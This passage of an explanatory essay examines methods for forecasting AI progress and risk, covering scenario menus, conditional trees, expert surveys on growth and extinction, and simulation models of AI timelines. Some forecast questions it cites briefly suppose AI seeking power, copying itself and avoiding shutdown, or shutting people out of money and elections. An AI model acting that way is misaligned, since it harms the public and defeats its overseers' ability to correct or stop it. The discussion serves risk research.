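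Calculating the total risk still requires the scenario probabilities. On the invented menu, slow progress has a 30% chance and adds 0.30 × 0.08% = 0.024% to the risk by 2030, while rapid progress adds 0.20 × 1% = 0.2%. If the risk under moderate progress is between 0.08% and 1%, the total is between 0.26% and 0.72%. The range is this wide because moderate progress is the likeliest scenario. Someone who only wants to compare the risks under rapid and slow progress doesn't need the scenario probabilities.

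The scenarios in the 2030 forecasts describe AI at the end of that year, so a catastrophe by then would come before anyone knew which scenario had come true. A disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would probably interrupt AI research, and might turn what would have been a rapid scenario into a slow one.

### Growth and jobs by scenario

The Forecasting Research Institute's economic survey used the scenarios in the same way, for a longer list of outcomes. Its final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public, who spent an average of eight hours on it. They forecast each outcome first without assuming a scenario, then under slow, moderate and rapid progress.

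| Median economist's forecast | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No scenario assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Unemployment, 2030 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2030 | 55.0% | 54.0% | 52.0% | 54.3% |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |

They also expected 59.3% of adults to be in the labour force at the start of 2030 under rapid progress, compared with 61.5% under slow progress.

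The economists gave slow progress an average probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Weighting their growth forecasts for each scenario by these probabilities gives 2.5%, the same as their forecast with no scenario assumed. Group medians don't have to match in this way, so the result suggests that the economists took the scenarios seriously when forecasting growth.

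The survey's growth forecast of 3.3% for a world in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks is far below the 15% in the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, but the two forecasts answer different questions. The extreme scenario supposes that AI actually performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, whereas the survey's scenarios describe only what AI can do. The institute told respondents that regulation, social norms and the difficulty of fitting AI into organisations could delay its use. Many economists expected such delays, and compared AI to electricity and the personal computer, which took decades to raise productivity. A reader who saw only the words "rapid" and "extreme" could easily think the forecasts conflict.

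Dropping the probabilities also doesn't fix problems with wording and anchoring. The institute's researchers suggest that respondents may have anchored too much on past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently.

### Disagreement about pace and about effects

Two economists can expect different growth because one thinks rapid AI progress is more likely, or because one thinks it would affect the economy more. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters mainly disagree about how fast AI will advance. The institute's conditional forecasts, mentioned in the first section, suggest instead that they mainly disagree about its economic effects.

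The institute's researchers started from the range each economist had given for growth, both under rapid progress and with no scenario assumed, and fitted a probability distribution to each range. From these and the economist's probability for rapid progress, they worked out what she must believe about slow and moderate progress taken together. They then pooled the distributions and divided up their variance, a standard measure of spread, using a rule known as the law of total variance:

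Var(growth) = average variance within scenarios + variance of the scenario averages

Each of these parts can be divided further into the uncertainty each economist expresses and the disagreement between economists. The shares for growth up to 2030 were as follows.

| Source of variance | Individual uncertainty | Disagreement between economists |
|---|---|---|
| What happens at a given pace of progress | 78.7% | 16.1% |
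| Which pace it will be | 4.9% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about effects was therefore about fifty times as large as disagreement about pace. The same pattern held for labour force participation in 2050, at 39.7% for effects and 0.2% for pace.

A rough calculation shows why. A quarter of the economists put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7% or less, and another quarter put it at 20% or more. Since growth is only about one percentage point higher under rapid progress than otherwise, moving from 6.7% to 20% raises expected growth by about 0.13 points. But when the economists all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points.

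The 0.3% is probably too low, because the calculation treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario. The economists disagreed about which of those two to expect, and the middle half of them gave slow progress a probability between 17% and 60%. The calculation counts this as disagreement about effects. Based on the gap between 2.0% and 2.6% growth, it makes up roughly 2% of the total variance. Counting it as disagreement about pace instead gives about 14% for effects and 2% for pace, so the conclusion still holds.

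The researchers also note that because each scenario combines several domains, two economists who assume "rapid progress" may picture different worlds, so some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about AI. The researchers think this matters little, because the economists' written explanations usually departed from the scenario in the same direction, towards better software and slower robots. The survey may also have missed the people with the most extreme views on AI progress.

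In the table, only about 5% of the variance in growth lies between scenarios, so someone who learned today whether progress will be rapid would be nearly as uncertain about economic growth in the next few years as before. The speed of progress therefore matters less to near-term growth than its prominence in the scenario menu suggests.

### A small tree

A forecaster can also begin with the outcome she cares about, look for earlier events that would change its probability, and record them in a conditional tree. Each branching point, or node, is a yes-or-no event, and each branch has a probability given the outcomes of the events before it.

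Suppose the author of the invented menu wants an early sign of rapid progress by 2030. She picks a nearer event, such as a leading laboratory letting AI run most of its research without human direction by the end of 2028, and gives it a 60% chance.

| By the end of 2028 | Chance | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| It doesn't happen | 40% | 5% | 2% |

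The contributions must add up to her original 20%, because the tree only divides the same belief into two cases. But it adds a plan for changing her mind, which is to raise the 20% to 30% if the event happens and lower it to 5% if it doesn't.

The usual way to measure what such a question is worth comes from information theory. The uncertainty, or entropy, of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

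H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

and its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and an outcome that is certain has none. At 20%, the author's uncertainty about rapid progress is 0.72 bits. If the event happens it rises to 0.88 bits, since 30% is closer to a coin toss, and if the event doesn't happen it falls to 0.29. On average it will be 0.60 × 0.88 + 0.40 × 0.29 = 0.64 bits. The question is therefore worth about 0.08 bits, or 11% of the uncertainty she started with.

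The question's value in money depends on the decision it informs. The earlier safeguard costs $10 million and saves $40 million if progress is rapid, so it is worth buying only if the probability of rapid progress is above 25%. At 20%, she wouldn't buy it. If she can wait until the end of 2028 to decide, she will buy it only if the event happens. The probability of rapid progress would then be 30%, and the safeguard's expected gain would be 0.30 × $40 million − $10 million = $2 million. The event has a 60% chance of happening, so the question is worth 0.60 × $2 million = $1.2 million to her.

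Another question might move her to 24% with a probability of five in six and to zero otherwise. That question is worth 0.06 bits, nearly as much as the first, but neither answer would take her above 25%, so it would not help her decide on this purchase. Measuring questions in bits helps to find those that could change a belief, but someone with a particular decision to make should also check whether any answer would change that decision.

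### How the institute built its trees

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute applied this idea to the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100, which it defined as the world population falling below 5,000. The project ran from May 2022 to October 2023, so its forecasts reflect what people thought when AI was far weaker than it is in 2026.

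The researchers interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk or machine learning, and three superforecasters. They found the experts through their funder and their own contacts. Thirteen of the 21 experts put the chance of extinction above 10%. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers offered a $1,000 prize for a question that turned out to be among the most informative.

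The interviewer first asked for the interviewee's probability of extinction, then for events that could happen by 2030, had at least a 10% chance, and would raise that probability a lot. The interviewee chose the best one, filled in details, and gave a new probability of extinction assuming it had happened. They repeated this for 2050 and 2070, usually assuming that the earlier events had occurred, which produced a chronological series of events that each raised the probability. The researchers soon let people choose their own years, because these dates were too late for those who expected AI to advance quickly. With people who were already very worried, they sometimes looked for events that would lower the probability instead.

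The suggestions were usually too vague to be judged true or false. One expert proposed a "warning shot" in which AI deprives many people of control over their own lives. The researchers turned this into a list of conditions for 2030, any one of which would count, such as AI systems in some country freezing the assets of at least 1% of the population for a year or keeping at least 5% of adults from voting in a national election. They wrote 75 questions this way and adjusted thresholds that made an answer too close to certain.

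Eight superforecasters then gave quick answers to all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers used these answers, and the choices of five colleagues who stood in for worried experts, to pick 11 of their questions for a longer survey. They later added two more. The superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question in the longer survey. Eleven experts each answered a few questions chosen at random, so each question had only four to six expert answers.

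For every question, respondents gave the chance that the event would happen and the chance of extinction if it did. Together with their overall probability of extinction, these determine the chance of extinction if the event doesn't happen. In the small tree, someone who gives 20% for extinction overall, 60% for the event and 30% for extinction if it happens must give (20 − 18)/40 = 5% for extinction if it doesn't. McCaslin and colleagues then calculated the information in the question and divided it by the person's total uncertainty about extinction. A question that completely resolved this uncertainty would score 100%, and the invented question about laboratories scores 11%.

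| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of money, elections, travel, the internet, housing or jobs by 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, doubles every two years to 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| A panel of experts judges by 2030 that extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and fairly cheap | 1.37% | 0.18% |
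| Developers shut down an expensive AI by 2050 because it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, spending on AI is high, experts think it very hard to make it safe, and politicians pay little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned (it pursues the goals people intend) | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. Their highest-scoring question, at 6.34%, was one the experts didn't see, about AI unintentionally killing more than a million people by 2050 without an effective response. The experts learned most from questions about whether researchers had managed to align AI. With samples this small, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

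To build a full tree, the researchers took four of the superforecasters' best questions and asked about all 16 combinations of answers. Seven people replied, and their average probability of extinction was 0.94%. They gave a 2.82% chance that experts would judge the pathogens feasible and AI would cause the million deaths, in which case their probability of extinction would rise to 6.21%. It would rise to about 10%, or 10.7 times the initial probability, if all four events happened, and fall to 0.3 times the initial probability if none did.

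The 0.94% average depends heavily on one of the seven respondents. The same group averaged 0.25% in July 2023, and the rise came from two people who changed their minds before answering the later survey in 2024. One of them went from 1% to 4.2%, and that 4.2% answer contributes 0.6 points of the 0.94%.

The 16 combinations are also exclusive and cover every possibility, so partition dependence could affect them as it affects a menu, though there is some sign that it had little influence. The case with both the pathogens and the deaths covers four of the 16 combinations. Under the formula for the pull towards equal shares, with λ at 0.7, nobody could have given that case less than 7.5%, but the superforecasters averaged 2.82%. The formula is unreliable for small probabilities, but superforecasters do seem able to report a low probability when they believe it.

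### Did the interviews find better questions?

McCaslin and colleagues compared their interview questions with ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold Markets, such as whether an AI would pass a version of the Turing test. The same superforecasters rated both sets. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative, a gap unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.025). Among those due between 2040 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but that gap could more easily be chance (p = 0.10). Nine of the 13 interview questions beat the best popular question, which scored 0.28%.

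The comparison favours the interviews in several ways. The forecasting sites weren't trying to find questions that shed light on extinction, as the researchers acknowledge. The interview average also depends heavily on one superforecaster, who thought there was only a 0.5% chance that AI would shut people out of ordinary life by 2030, but would then have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. The question scored 25% for this person. Without that answer, the average for the interview questions due by 2030 would fall by about a third, though they would still be well ahead of the forecasting sites' questions.

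The filter seems to have mattered as much as the interviews. Most questions in the longer survey were chosen because they had done well in the quick round. As a check, the researchers also included two drawn at random from the lower half, and these averaged 0.14%, almost the same as the 0.12% for the popular questions. Two questions are too few to be sure, but anyone copying the method should expect an expert interview to produce many questions no better than those already on a website, and should plan to sort them.

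Scores also changed when the same people answered again. For questions due by 2030, the superforecasters' scores in the longer survey were almost uncorrelated with those they gave in the quick round two months earlier (a correlation of 0.03). Every superforecaster scored the revenue question at zero in the quick round, but it ranked second in the longer survey. For the later questions the correlation was 0.99, though a few extreme answers may account for much of that. Respondents had more time in the longer survey, and the researchers rewrote at least one question, so the changes aren't all noise.

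Such instability is likely because small changes in the probabilities can change the measure a lot. In the small tree, if the author raises the chance of rapid progress given the event from 30% to 32%, the other branch must fall from 5% to 2% to keep her overall probability at 20%, and the question's value rises from 0.08 bits to 0.12. If she lowers it to 28%, the other branch rises to 8% and the value drops to 0.05. Few people can tell a 28% chance from a 32% chance, yet the difference more than doubles the score. Rankings of questions by information are therefore rough, especially when they are based on eight people.

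### The worried and the sceptical

If people disagree about AI risk because they expect different things in the next few years, near-term questions could settle the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) reports a test of this idea by the Forecasting Research Institute, which brought together 22 people with opposed views in April and May 2023. The concerned group had 11 experts, recommended by the funder's staff and by people in the effective altruism community, and the sceptical group had nine superforecasters and two experts. For eight weeks they read, debated and looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31.

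The sceptics' median probability moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said their changes didn't come from the project's arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap between the groups, since each could summarise the other's case well.

The near-term questions explained little of the disagreement. The median pair of participants, one from each group, had a gap of 22.7 percentage points, and they expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow it by about 1.2 points, or 5%. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would worry the sceptics, who wanted to see real demonstrations, and a "no" after years of progress would reassure the concerned group.

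The effect is small partly because sceptics start from such low probabilities. If an event made a sceptic ten times as worried, her probability would rise from 0.12% to 1.2%, still nearly 19 points below someone at 20%. Both may also move in the same direction, so a question can be informative to each of them without bringing them much closer. For at least half the people in each group, some question was at least 5% to 10% as informative as knowing the final answer.

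In the invented menu, even a good question leaves most of the gap between two forecasters. Suppose the menu's author, who gives rapid progress 20%, argues with the rival who gives it 60%. The rival thinks the laboratory event has a 90% chance of happening, and puts rapid progress at 65% if it does and 15% if it doesn't, which gives 58.5% + 1.5% = 60%. If the event happens, the author will be at 30% and the rival at 65%, a gap of 35 points. If it doesn't, they will be at 5% and 15%, a gap of 10 points. Using 75%, the midpoint of their probabilities for the event, the expected gap is about 29 points, down from 40. The question therefore closes more than a quarter of the gap, far more than any question the real participants could find.

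The groups were closer on some longer-term questions. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. Over the next thousand years, the median sceptic saw a 30% chance of a severe outcome, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the median concerned participant saw a 40% chance. But the concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450. They also disagreed about whether AI would develop dangerous goals and how well society would respond. Like the economists, they differed a great deal about the consequences of capable AI, and a menu that divides the future only by the speed of AI progress would capture little of this disagreement.

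The institute's researchers note that the result has a natural limit, because if one question could settle a large disagreement, people who knew its likely answer would already disagree less. The researchers also asked about each question separately, so they couldn't say how much several answers together would reduce the disagreement in 2030.

### Are conditional judgments reliable?

People find conditional forecasts hard to make. In McCaslin and colleagues' survey, forecasters often gave inconsistent answers at first. In the small tree, an example would be giving rapid progress a 20% chance overall, the event 60%, and rapid progress 40% if the event happens. The event and rapid progress would then have a 24% chance of occurring together, more than the 20% for rapid progress overall. The researchers programmed the survey to catch this version of the conjunction fallacy and prompt people to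 revise.

The economists' survey had a similar problem, even though its researchers checked for contradictions and contacted people about them. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' fitted distributions were incoherent, depending on the question. Suppose an economist gives rapid progress a 30% chance and says growth would have a variance of 2 if it happened, but gives growth a variance of only 0.5 when no scenario is assumed. Rapid progress would contribute 0.30 × 2 = 0.6 to the overall variance, which is impossible because the total is only 0.5. The researchers removed such cases from their analysis of disagreement. Some may result from the curves the researchers fitted rather than from the economists' answers.

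Coherent answers can still be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they didn't know whether people make accurate conditional forecasts, and that there was little experimental evidence on how best to ask for them. Scoring is slow because a conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition occurs. In the small tree, there is a 60% chance that nobody will be able to score the 5% forecast. The institute has tried conditional trees on baseball games, where results come quickly, and suggests asking its participants again after 2030 to see whether they change their forecasts by as much as they predicted.

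A conditional probability also doesn't show what would happen if somebody intervened. McCaslin and colleagues let interviewees name any event that would change their estimate, whether or not it would cause the outcome. Suppose the chance of rapid progress depends only on whether an investment boom continues. If it continues, which has a 60% chance, laboratories hand their research to AI and rapid progress has a 30% chance. If it ends, they don't, and rapid progress has a 5% chance. This produces the same small tree. But a government that banned AI-run research during the boom would leave the chance of rapid progress at 30% rather than lower it to 5%.

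The same caution applies to comparisons of slow and rapid progress. The median economist forecast 55% labour force participation in 2050 under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. The institute's researchers attribute this difference, around 10 million workers, to AI, but add that rapid and slow worlds probably differ in other ways. The cybercrime forecasts have the same weakness, since a world with rapid progress might also have more money at stake online.

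Researchers who want to learn about causes have to ask about them. In the economic survey, the institute also asked respondents to estimate the effects of six policies, and told them to ignore the political conditions that might lead a government to adopt them. The median economist thought support for retraining would raise participation in 2030 by half a percentage point. That question at least describes something a government could do, though the answer is hard to check.

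Trees can also distort probabilities, because the pull towards 50% that psychologists have measured on yes-or-no questions could affect every node. With λ at 0.7, the author of the small tree would write 57% for the event, 36% for rapid progress if the event happens and 18.5% if it doesn't. Together these imply a 28% chance of rapid progress, when she believes it is 20%. On the invented menu of three scenarios she would write 24%, which is closer to her belief. The tree's distorted figures would also lead her to buy the $10 million safeguard and to underrate the question, because they reduce its apparent value from 0.08 bits to 0.03.

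These figures assume that the pull is as strong in a tree as in a simple question, which may not be true of experienced forecasters. McCaslin and colleagues partly guarded against this pull by asking for the overall probability first and checking it against the branches. An author working alone can do the same. If her branches add up to 28% and her direct estimate was 20%, she should find out why before publishing either.

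A short tree can miss ways of reaching the outcome. The author might give rapid progress only a 5% chance without the laboratory event because she can think of no other route to it. But a new kind of chip might make existing methods much cheaper, or laboratories might hand over their research in March 2029, three months too late to count. If the right figure for that branch is 15%, the total is 18% + 6% = 24%.

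This error is smaller than it would be in a chain that treats every step as necessary, because such a chain gives forgotten routes no probability. In the superforecasters' tree, the risk of extinction would fall to 0.3 of its starting level if none of the four events happened, so they clearly thought extinction could happen in other ways. Research on fault trees for cars suggests that people give such routes too little probability. When an analyst removed specific causes from the diagram, people didn't add enough to "all other problems." An interviewer needs only a few minutes to ask directly for the chance of the outcome on the "no" branch and list a few ways it could happen there. In most of their survey, McCaslin and colleagues calculated that chance by subtraction instead of asking for it, so any route a forecaster forgot could only have shown up in her overall estimate.

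## Is it better to forecast the variables than the scenarios?

A conditional tree traces one outcome back through the events that lead to it, but most planners care about several outcomes at once. They can use variable-based decomposition, in which the forecaster lists the quantities that matter, forecasts each one, states how they depend on each other, and names scenarios only at the end. Each scenario is then a set of possible futures defined by those quantities, such as every version of 2030 in which AI completes month-long software projects and assists in at least a quarter of work hours.

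The invented menu's author might instead forecast four variables for the end of 2030: the length of software task that AI completes reliably, the share of work hours in which people use AI, AI's share of the country's electricity, and whether a binding international agreement on advanced AI is in force. Each of the first three gets a distribution, which gives a probability for any range of values. The agreement gets a single probability. In January 2031 people can measure or look up all four, so nobody has to judge whether the year was "moderate".

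### Eight futures from three forecasts

A simplified example with invented probabilities shows what a forecaster loses by going straight to scenarios. Suppose she answers three yes-or-no questions, giving rapid progress a 20% chance, wide adoption 50%, and coordinated regulation 30%. The answers can combine in eight ways. If the three are independent, the chance of each combination is a product, so rapid progress with wide adoption and no coordinated regulation has a chance of 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 7%.

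| Progress | Adoption | Coordinated regulation | If independent | If linked | Story on the menu? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | Wide | No | 7% | 8% | Yes |
| Rapid | Wide | Yes | 3% | 8% | Yes |
| Rapid | Narrow | No | 7% | 2% | |
| Rapid | Narrow | Yes | 3% | 2% | |
| Not rapid | Wide | No | 28% | 25.5% | Yes |
| Not rapid | Wide | Yes | 12% | 8.5% | |
| Not rapid | Narrow | No | 28% | 34.5% | Yes |
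| Not rapid | Narrow | Yes | 12% | 11.5% | |

Suppose she writes only the four stories marked in the last column. If the variables are independent, the stories' probabilities add up to 66%. Scaling them up to 100% changes her forecasts for the variables, even though her views have not changed. "Rapid" falls from 20% to 10/66, or 15%. Coordinated regulation falls from 30% to under 5%, because three of the four regulated futures have no story.

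The variables probably aren't independent. Better AI is more useful, so suppose wide adoption has an 80% chance if progress is rapid and 42.5% if it isn't. Alarm about rapid progress might also bring governments together, so suppose regulation has a 50% chance if progress is rapid and 25% otherwise. The separate forecasts are still 20% for rapid progress, 50% for wide adoption and 30% for regulation, but the chance of all three together rises from 3% to 8%. The same four stories now cover 76% of the probability. Scaling them to 100% gives rapid progress 21%, which is close to 20% only by luck, and gives regulation about 11% instead of 30%.

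You can learn very little from separate forecasts about how the variables are linked. If rapid progress has a 20% chance and regulation has a 30% chance, the chance of both could be anything from 0% to 20%. Even whether one makes the other more or less likely is open to argument, since a strict agreement might prevent rapid progress. A short list of scenarios also depends on assumptions about these links, but its author never has to write them down.

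### What the LEAP panel forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel is a current example of the first step. Besides the scenario question, it asks experts for numbers, usually as three quantiles. Each expert gives a 25th percentile, which she thinks the answer has a 25% chance of falling below, a median, and a 75th percentile, which she thinks the answer has a 25% chance of exceeding. The table shows what Murphy and colleagues reported from 2025.

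| Quantity | Median expert | Middle half of the experts' medians | Typical 25th and 75th percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours that generative AI assists, 2030 (4.1% in late 2024) | 18% | 9% to 30% | 9% and 28% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars, 2030 (0.27% in late 2024) | 20% | 10% to 40% | 8% and 35% |
| Share of sales of newly approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered ones, 2040 | 25% | 10% to 50% | 10% and 43% |

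The median expert also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030, up from about 1%, and 12% in 2040.

A reader can choose her own threshold for these forecasts. If "wide adoption" means that AI assists in at least 18% of work hours, a typical expert gives it a 50% chance, as in the worked example. The chance rises to 75% if the threshold is 9% of hours and falls to 25% if it is 28%. A hospital and a central bank can therefore use different thresholds without a new survey. Someone who has only the 23% for "rapid" can't change the threshold.

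Murphy and colleagues divided up this spread with the same method as the economists' survey. Across all the questions of this kind, 49% of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between experts. A planner who consults a single expert therefore misses about half of the variation, even if that expert reports their uncertainty honestly. When the institute pooled the curves it had fitted to each person's quantiles, the middle half of the pooled distribution for work hours in 2030 ran from 7.3% to 34.6%. Murphy and colleagues warn that the pooled distribution describes the range of opinion and isn't necessarily the most accurate forecast, because averaging well-calibrated distributions this way produces one that is not well calibrated.

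On FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, the median expert expected AI to score 75% by the end of 2030. According to Todd, it scored 94% by September 2026. Most forecasters expected AI to assist in 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. Forecasters mostly expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. AI's ability has run ahead of its adoption, which a single label of "moderate" or "rapid" would not show.

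The panel's numbers leave out most of the dependence between variables, because people answer each question separately. In a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores. This offers a clue about the dependence, but a pattern across people isn't the same as one person's belief about how two quantities move together. Epoch AI points out that someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because she thinks benchmarks are weak evidence about it.

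Conditional questions come closer to showing how variables are linked. In June and July 2026, the panel for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* forecast several outcomes under slow and rapid progress. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The forecast for US life expectancy in 2100 was 85 years in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one. Forecast life satisfaction hardly differed between the two. An author with limited time could use these results to decide which links to state carefully and which to treat as roughly zero.

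### Quantiles, ranges and inflation

An alternative to quantiles is to fix the ranges, often called bins, and ask for the probability of each. Bins are a list of options just as scenarios are, and people tend to spread probability evenly across them too.

Economists have studied this with inflation, where surveys commonly use preset ranges. *On Eliciting Subjective Probability Distributions of Expectations* (Boctor, Coibion and colleagues, 2024) compared the answers that the same American households gave to differently formatted questions in November 2020. One question listed ten ranges, from inflation of 12% or more down to deflation (falling prices) of 12% or more. Another let people name their own low, medium and high inflation rates and divide 100 points among them. A third asked for a single best guess.

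| | Ten fixed ranges | Best guess | Three values of their own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average inflation expected over the next year | 2.5% | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| Average uncertainty (standard deviation, in percentage points) | 4.0 | | 1.4 |

The averages limit the influence of extreme answers. Boctor and colleagues write in their introduction that people showed more uncertainty when they chose their own values, but the standard deviations they report indicate less.

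Half of the ten ranges were for falling prices, and many people gave these some probability, but almost nobody mentioned deflation when they could choose their own values. About 30% of respondents gave some probability to every range, including deflation above 12%, which the United States last saw in 1921. An equal spread over the ten ranges has an average of zero and is very wide, so a pull towards it would lower people's averages and make them look less certain, and both happened here. If people really believed the 4.1%, then λ in the formula for partition dependence is about 0.6.

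Fewer than 5% of the households gave the same lowest and highest possibilities in both formats. Boctor and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Becker and others, who varied the ranges and found that the average forecast changed with their midpoint and width. For unemployment, the results differed less between formats, and the order of the averages was reversed. Inflation reached 6.9% a year later, well above all three averages. The higher answers were therefore closer, but one surprising year can't show which format is better.

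Letting respondents choose freely also has problems. About a quarter of respondents effectively gave a single inflation rate a 100% probability. Many people find the question confusing, though LEAP's experts are less likely to.

LEAP's quantiles avoid the list of ranges, though nobody in the inflation study answered in that format. But people's ranges are usually too narrow, and quantile questions still need a starting point. For work hours, LEAP showed its panel a past level of 2%, taken from an early version of a study that now implies about 4.1%, so anyone who extrapolated from 2% began too low. Three quantiles also don't show how extreme an expert thinks the outcome could be. An expert who sees a 25% chance of more than 28% might be thinking of 30% or of 90%, and the fitted curve's treatment of that range rests on an assumption. In the June 2026 wave, the institute also published a one-in-ten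 figure. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gave a 10% chance that advanced economies would be growing by at least 10% a year in 2050, against a central forecast of 5%.

Forecasters can convert one format into the other. Morgenstern and Strijbis (2024), in *Forecasting migration movements using prediction markets*, let people trade contracts on ranges of immigration figures and drew a line through the cumulative probabilities. If traders put 40% on fewer than 10,000 arrivals and 30% on 10,000 to 25,000, the median lies a third of the way through the second range, at 15,000. The conversion carries over any distortion that the ranges caused. Asking the same person both ways is a more useful check. An expert whose 75th percentile is 28% should give a 25% chance of a value above 28%.

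### A grid of compatible values

Planners who want combinations without probabilities use a related technique called morphological analysis. They list the variables and the values each can take, form every combination, and delete those whose values can't go together. The Centre for Future Generations built its AI scenarios from nine yes-or-no variables, which have 512 combinations.

Adding a variable that nearly repeats another would double the size of the grid and fill it with impossible futures. The Centre's team kept variables that could change major policy decisions and were as causally separate as possible. It dropped a global economic crisis because that would matter mainly by reducing the money for AI development, and job losses because they would mostly follow from how well AI could work on its own.

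The team then examined the variables in pairs and threes instead of reading 512 descriptions. For example, it ruled out a full US–China race in a world where AI can't greatly speed up AI research, which removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. It also ruled out worlds without an international agreement where one developer is a year ahead of everyone but the US leads China by less than a year. These two rules alone leave 336 combinations.

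Deleting a combination means forecasting it at 0%, and some of the deletions are questionable. A government might launch a $10 billion programme because it fears what AI could do later, whether or not AI can already speed up research. The rule about a front-runner works only if that developer is American, because if a Chinese company were a year ahead of everyone, the American lead would also be below a year. Giving such combinations a low probability would be safer than deleting them, but a full set of probabilities for the grid requires 511 separate numbers.

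The Centre wrote its scenarios first and then chose numbers to match them. For instance, it assumed that the computing power in the largest training run would at first grow by a factor of 2.5 a year in its Plateau scenario and 3.5 in Take-off, with growth slowing later. It advises readers to compare scenarios instead of relying on any one figure. In a variable-based forecast, forecasters estimate the numbers first and use them to decide which scenarios are worth describing.

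### Simulation models

A simulation model represents the dependence between variables as equations. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, maintains one for the speed of AI development. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains a simplified version with three inputs: how much AI speeds up programmers now, how quickly that gain doubles, and the speed-up that corresponds to the milestone.

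In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 times, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20 times. The gain over unaided work must then grow from 1 to 19:

months needed = 5 × log₂(19/1) = 5 × 4.25 ≈ 21

This gives May 2028, but the date depends heavily on the inputs. METR had measured a speed-up of at most 1.2 times, though it thought this was too low because programmers who found AI most useful were less likely to join the study. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to May 2029. Starting from the speed-up of about 4 times that Anthropic's staff reported moves it to September 2027.

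The full model draws its inputs from distributions, runs many times and counts how often a milestone arrives by a given date. It can also set the requirement for the Automated Coder from the length of software tasks that AI completes or from companies' revenue. All three methods gave similar dates. The three forecasters then weighted the methods and added their own judgment.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
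|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

These people share a model and still disagree. Kokotajlo puts the chance by the end of 2030 above 90%, while Lifland puts it somewhat over half. All three forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. A planner who wants the actual chance has to account for the possibility that regulation or caution slows them down. That possibility is one of the links in the table of eight futures.

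A model lets readers trace a change in a forecast to its causes, which they can't do with a single probability in a list of scenarios. When Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) listed the reasons, including that he had cut his doubling time for task length from 5.5 months to 4.

Forecasters can also update a model directly with new evidence. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7 times, and kept only the model runs that matched that figure. The median date for an AI that could replace a company's entire research staff became February 2027. Simpler extrapolations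 gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now think this milestone will probably come in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

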